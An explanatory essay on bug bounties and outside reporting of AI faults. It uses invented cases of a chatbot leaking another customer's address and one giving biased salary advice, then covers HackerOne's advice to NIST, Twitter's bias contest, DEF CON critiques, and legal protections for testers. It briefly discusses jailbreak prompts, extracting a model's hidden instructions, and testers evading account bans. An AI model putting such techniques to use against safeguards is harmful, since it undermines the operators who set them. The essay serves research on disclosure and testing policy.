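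Warner's objection is weaker for outside reporting than for red teaming. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all included AI in their bug bounties under the second option, which is not limited to frontier models, and at least some of those bounties covered products already in use. The larger gap by the end of 2024 was in the kinds of fault the companies would pay for, which Warner did not raise in his letters.

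### The commitments in 2026

The July 2023 commitments still stand on paper, since the later withdrawal of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them. But nobody is assigned to monitor them, so their force depends on the companies' reputations and the possibility of an FTC case. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside reporting is not among them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. However,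 an auditor examines only what the company hired it to examine, and the accord offers nothing to outsiders who find faults uninvited.

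## How outside reporting works for AI and where it falls short

Outside reporting works much better for some faults in AI systems than for others. Two invented reports illustrate the difference. One is about a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about orders, and the other is about a recruitment site's chatbot that suggests what salary a job seeker should ask for. Both companies run a bug bounty that covers their AI.

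### A chatbot that reveals another customer's data

A tester opens two accounts at the furniture shop and places an order from each. While logged in to one account, she gives the chatbot the order number from the other, and it replies with the name and delivery address on that order. She sends the shop her exact prompts, the time and a screenshot.

The employee who does triage repeats the steps in her report and gets the same address. The chatbot might refuse on some attempts, but one success is enough to prove the fault, because no customer should ever see someone else's address. He then checks that nobody has already reported it. He rates the severity as high because order numbers run in sequence, so an attacker could collect every customer's address.

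A programmer finds that the software behind the chatbot looks up orders without checking who is asking. She adds the check and does not change the model. The tester tries again and fails, and the shop pays the tester the listed price for a severe fault, say $3,000. The whole process might take a week.

### A chatbot that gives biased answers

Another tester suspects that the recruitment site's chatbot suggests lower salaries to women. He submits the same CV under a woman's name and then a man's, and gets suggestions of $58,000 and $61,000. This proves very little, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

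He tries 20 CVs, each under both names. The woman's version gets the lower figure 12 times and the man's 8 times. An unbiased chatbot would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. So he tries 200 CVs, and the split is 120 to 80. The proportion is the same, but an unbiased chatbot would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time.

The company has to run hundreds of prompts to reproduce the report, and it may get a different result if it has updated the model since. It then has to decide how serious a small average gap is when it affects thousands of people. If someone else reports lower figures for Polish names, the company must decide whether that is a new fault or the same one.

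A programmer cannot fix this fault by adding a missing check. The company could remove names before the model reads the CVs, but the model might still infer a person's sex from a career break or membership of a women's football team. It could retrain the model, but would then have to test it on new CVs and check that its answers had not become worse for another group. It could also stop the model from suggesting salaries. Since nobody can say exactly when the fault is gone, it would not be sensible for the company to wait for a complete repair before paying the tester.

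### HackerOne's advice to NIST

In February 2024, while Mickos still ran HackerOne, the company advised NIST on how to test AI systems. Much of the advice addresses the difficulties in the salary example.

HackerOne recommended precise objectives, because testers can satisfy a vague one without finding anything the client cares about. A client that asks for a harmful image, for instance, should specify what the image must contain. The recruitment site could ask testers to find a group of people who receive suggestions at least 3% lower than others with the same CV. Testers also need to know what the system is for and what safeguards it already has.

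Some of the advice, including engagements of 15 to 60 days and a fixed fee plus rewards, came from the playbook by Rice and colleagues. Someone who tests 200 CVs and finds no gap has done useful work, but an ordinary bounty would pay them nothing. The fixed fee solves this, although the client then has to choose its testers or limit their number.

HackerOne thought testing with no end date could work better for systems that change rapidly, and Mickos made a similar case for continuous testing. HackerOne also recommended that testers of offensive material be consenting adults and have breaks and mental health support.

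The separate channel that HackerOne recommended for non-security flaws makes sense here, since the programmer who repaired the shop's order lookup may know little about measuring discrimination. But an outsider may not know which channel to use. For example, a report about a chatbot that reveals private information only about people with foreign names would belong in both.

### Twitter's bias bounty

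HackerOne cited a contest it had hosted for Twitter in 2021 as an example of a successful public exercise. Twitter cropped photos with an algorithm that predicted which part of a picture mattered most. It gave entrants the model and the cropping code, so they could test them on large numbers of pictures, and asked for quantitative and qualitative evidence of harm.

Twitter opened the contest on 30 July and announced the winners on 8 August, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). The five prizes came to $7,000. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Algorithm Found to Favor Photos of Young, Pretty White People* (2021) reports that Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize for finding that the algorithm favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. 9to5Mac reported that other winners found it cropped out elderly and disabled people and favoured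 Latin script over Arabic.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, told Tech Brew that the hardest task was writing the rules for scoring entries. Her team found plenty of research on types of harm but very little that put a value on each. The final rules considered the type of harm, the damage it did and how many users it affected. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* shows why scoring is difficult. It tested the algorithm for class bias on photos labelled by household income, and found that the algorithm favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. It isn't obvious how severe that bias is or whom it harms most.

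A contest avoids part of this problem because the judges only have to rank the entries, whereas a bounty program has to set a price for each fault.

HackerOne told NIST that hackers had played a crucial role in uncovering bias in Twitter's algorithms. The hackers did add to what Twitter knew, but the company had already confirmed that its photo-cropping algorithm treated people unequally, after users complained in October 2020. Twitter's main remedy was to use the algorithm less, and its *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) reports that the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped in May 2021, two months before the contest. The contest is therefore good evidence that outsiders can document bias within days, but weak evidence that their reports lead to repairs.

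### Objections to relying on red teaming

Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety*, published the day after President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, reported that some experts thought policymakers were already relying too heavily on red teaming. Ranjit Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, said that red teams help when the problem is clearly defined, but that companies and governments had not settled what models should be allowed to share. He did not think red teams could deal with larger questions about bias. His colleague Brian J. Chen said that enthusiasm for red teaming had pushed aside other ways of holding companies accountable, such as assessing an algorithm's likely effects on people. David Brumley, who runs a security testing company, wanted more attention to models' algorithms and data sources, and less to their outputs.

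HackerOne accepted part of this, telling NIST that red teaming was important but must not replace other safeguards, such as vulnerability management, the routine tracking and repair of known weaknesses. Its call for precise objectives also fits Singh's point about clear problems. But HackerOne was more optimistic about bias, and sold bias reviews. Twitter's contest supports both sides to some extent. Entrants measured biases that the company had not listed, but they could not decide for Twitter whether an algorithm should crop people's photos.

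Hackers raised a more radical objection in early 2025, after Mickos had left HackerOne. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON Franklin's report on the 2024 conference, produced with the University of Chicago, has a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In it, Sven Cattell, who ran the conference's AI exercises, argued that the public cannot properly red-team a model because its developer's documentation rarely makes clear what the model is supposed to do. Developers publish documents called model cards that are meant to describe their models, but Cattell thought most of them failed to do so. If the recruitment site has never said how its chatbot should arrive at a salary, it can respond to the bias report by saying that the chatbot works as intended.

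This argument is strongest for behaviour that is acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. A security firm may want a model to write attack code for testing its own systems, while most companies would not. The argument matters much less for the furniture shop's chatbot, since it is clear even without a model card that the chatbot should not give out strangers' addresses.

Cattell still supported outside testing. At the 2024 conference, nearly 500 people took part in an exercise where a model's makers told them what the model was for and helped them improve their reports. The organisers paid 48 people a total of $7,850, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before. Cattell concluded that companies should adapt vulnerability disclosure programmes to AI. He wanted each report to describe the flaw and give statistical proof that the model's safeguards fail too easily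 in a situation the developer meant to cover, which is roughly what the tester with 200 CVs supplied.

The organisers also wanted something like the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a shared public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, wrote that language models had no such database and that there was no way to report a model's unexpected behaviour. The second claim is overstated, because OpenAI had offered a form for this since 2023 and Anthropic paid for some safety reports. But a tester who found the same fault in five companies' chatbots had no single place to report it.

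*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that HackerOne's Cohen and Sherrets wrote with academics and other experts, proposes a remedy. Cohen and Sherrets say it calls for standard reports of AI flaws, clear rules and legal protection for testers, and a central hub that passes reports on. The hub would be useful because flaws can carry over from one system to another. If the recruitment site had licensed its model, for example, other companies using that model might also need to see the bias report.

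### Legal risks to testers

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". The policy covers the tester who found the address leak. It may not cover the one who tested CVs, because he was looking for unfairness rather than a security flaw. It also does not stop a company from suing.

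In April, Cohen asked the department in HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) to extend the policy to testing for bias, toxic content, misinformation and other harms outside security. In October, HackerOne (2024) welcomed the news that the department was revising its guidance on disclosure programmes to include AI. This met only part of Cohen's request, because such guidance helps companies write their rules but does not cover prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge. Mickos was still chief executive at both points. A year later, after he had left, Cohen wrote in HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government had yet to extend protection to this broader research.

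HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which it had co-founded, also supported a copyright exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the government considers exemptions every three years. The Justice Department's criminal division and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, backed the effort.

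The government refused the exemption in October 2024, shortly before Mickos left. In U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, called the research valuable but found that the law probably did not forbid it in the first place:

- A tester who opens a new account after a ban uses a valid password, so he has not broken a lock.
- A tester who slows down his requests to stay under a usage limit is complying with the limit.
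- A model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the tester has not disabled anything.

She added that an unnecessary exemption might suggest that similar research without one was illegal. The telecommunications agency disagreed on one point, because it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could be illegal.

Perlmutter accepted that testers had problems, but she traced them to the companies' control over their own services. The image generator Midjourney repeatedly banned a tester, who lost his subscription fees but finished his project by opening new accounts. Other researchers limited their tests of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. An exemption from copyright law would not have helped in either case. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian of Congress agreed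 that the issue deserved attention from Congress and regulators.

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, welcomed the decision. According to *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024), he said good-faith testers could now use the techniques Perlmutter had discussed without fear of reprisal under the copyright act. This is somewhat too confident, because a court could disagree with Perlmutter, and other techniques may still be risky. But her reasoning would help a tester defend himself.

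### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

If the companies' own rules are the main obstacle, the companies can remove it. On 20 January 2026, more than a year after Mickos left, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to support the researcher if a third party sues. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, which often forbid automated data collection. The tester with 200 CVs would probably need that exemption. Authorisation should also make a criminal charge much less likely, because the anti-hacking law prohibits unauthorised access.

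HackerOne's help page *Safe Harbor* also says that a company cannot withdraw protection retroactively and should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. But adopting the terms does not add any systems to the company's bounty. Companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne's older one for security research applies to new programmes by default.

The terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the recruitment site runs on another developer's model, the company can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but it cannot stop the developer from suspending the tester's account or suing the tester. The company's promise to support the tester would help with a lawsuit but not with a suspension.

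Neither HackerOne's announcement nor its help page named a company that had adopted the AI terms. The help page lists General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence only as examples of organisations that offer safe harbor in general. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that adopters could display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, and that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside research. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, told researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. This is reasonable for a data leak, which one example can prove, but awkward for bias, which may take hundreds of prompts to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

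### Repair as the bottleneck

Even with legal protection and a clear report, a tester depends on the company to fix the fault. Under Sprague, HackerOne has come to see fixing faults as the main difficulty. Its June 2026 press release, *H1 Platform Delivers Continuous Threat Exposure Management at AI Scale*, repeats Cohen's figure of a 92% yearly rise in submissions and says that fixes lag far behind.

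HackerOne's co-founder Rice wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the company received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and that about a quarter were valid, much the same share as before. That implies nearly 12,000 real vulnerabilities in a month, but also some 35,000 reports that somebody had to read and reject, about 15,000 more than a year earlier.

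In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, Aggarwal and Singh examined vulnerability repairs over the twelve months to March 2026. The average time to repair a vulnerability fell by about 80%, but the number of repairs each month fell by about 46%, and the backlog of confirmed, unrepaired vulnerabilities grew more than 21-fold. The share of the most critical vulnerabilities that companies resolved fell from over 83% to under 40%.

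These figures are compatible because the average counts only vulnerabilities that have been fixed. Suppose a team fixes five easy vulnerabilities in two days each and five hard ones in 60 days each, for an average of 31 days. If it gives up on the hard ones, its average falls to two days, but it fixes half as many. Aggarwal and Singh suspect that companies are doing something similar. Both work for HackerOne, which sells tools for dealing with the backlog.

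Other companies' experience suggests that triage is also a bottleneck. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that show no real security impact, as well as an increase in legitimate ones. According to Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports, product knowledge scales triage*, the software project curl ended its paid bounty after large numbers of poor or automated submissions strained its reviewers.

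HackerOne's figures cover every kind of system on its platform, so they do not show how long AI flaws go unrepaired. The company's conclusion fits the furniture shop well, since AI tools can quickly find a missing check, which a programmer must then add. It fits the recruitment site less well. AI tools could run the 200 CVs in minutes, but people would still have to agree on what counts as unfair before anyone could say that the chatbot was faulty or that a repair had worked.
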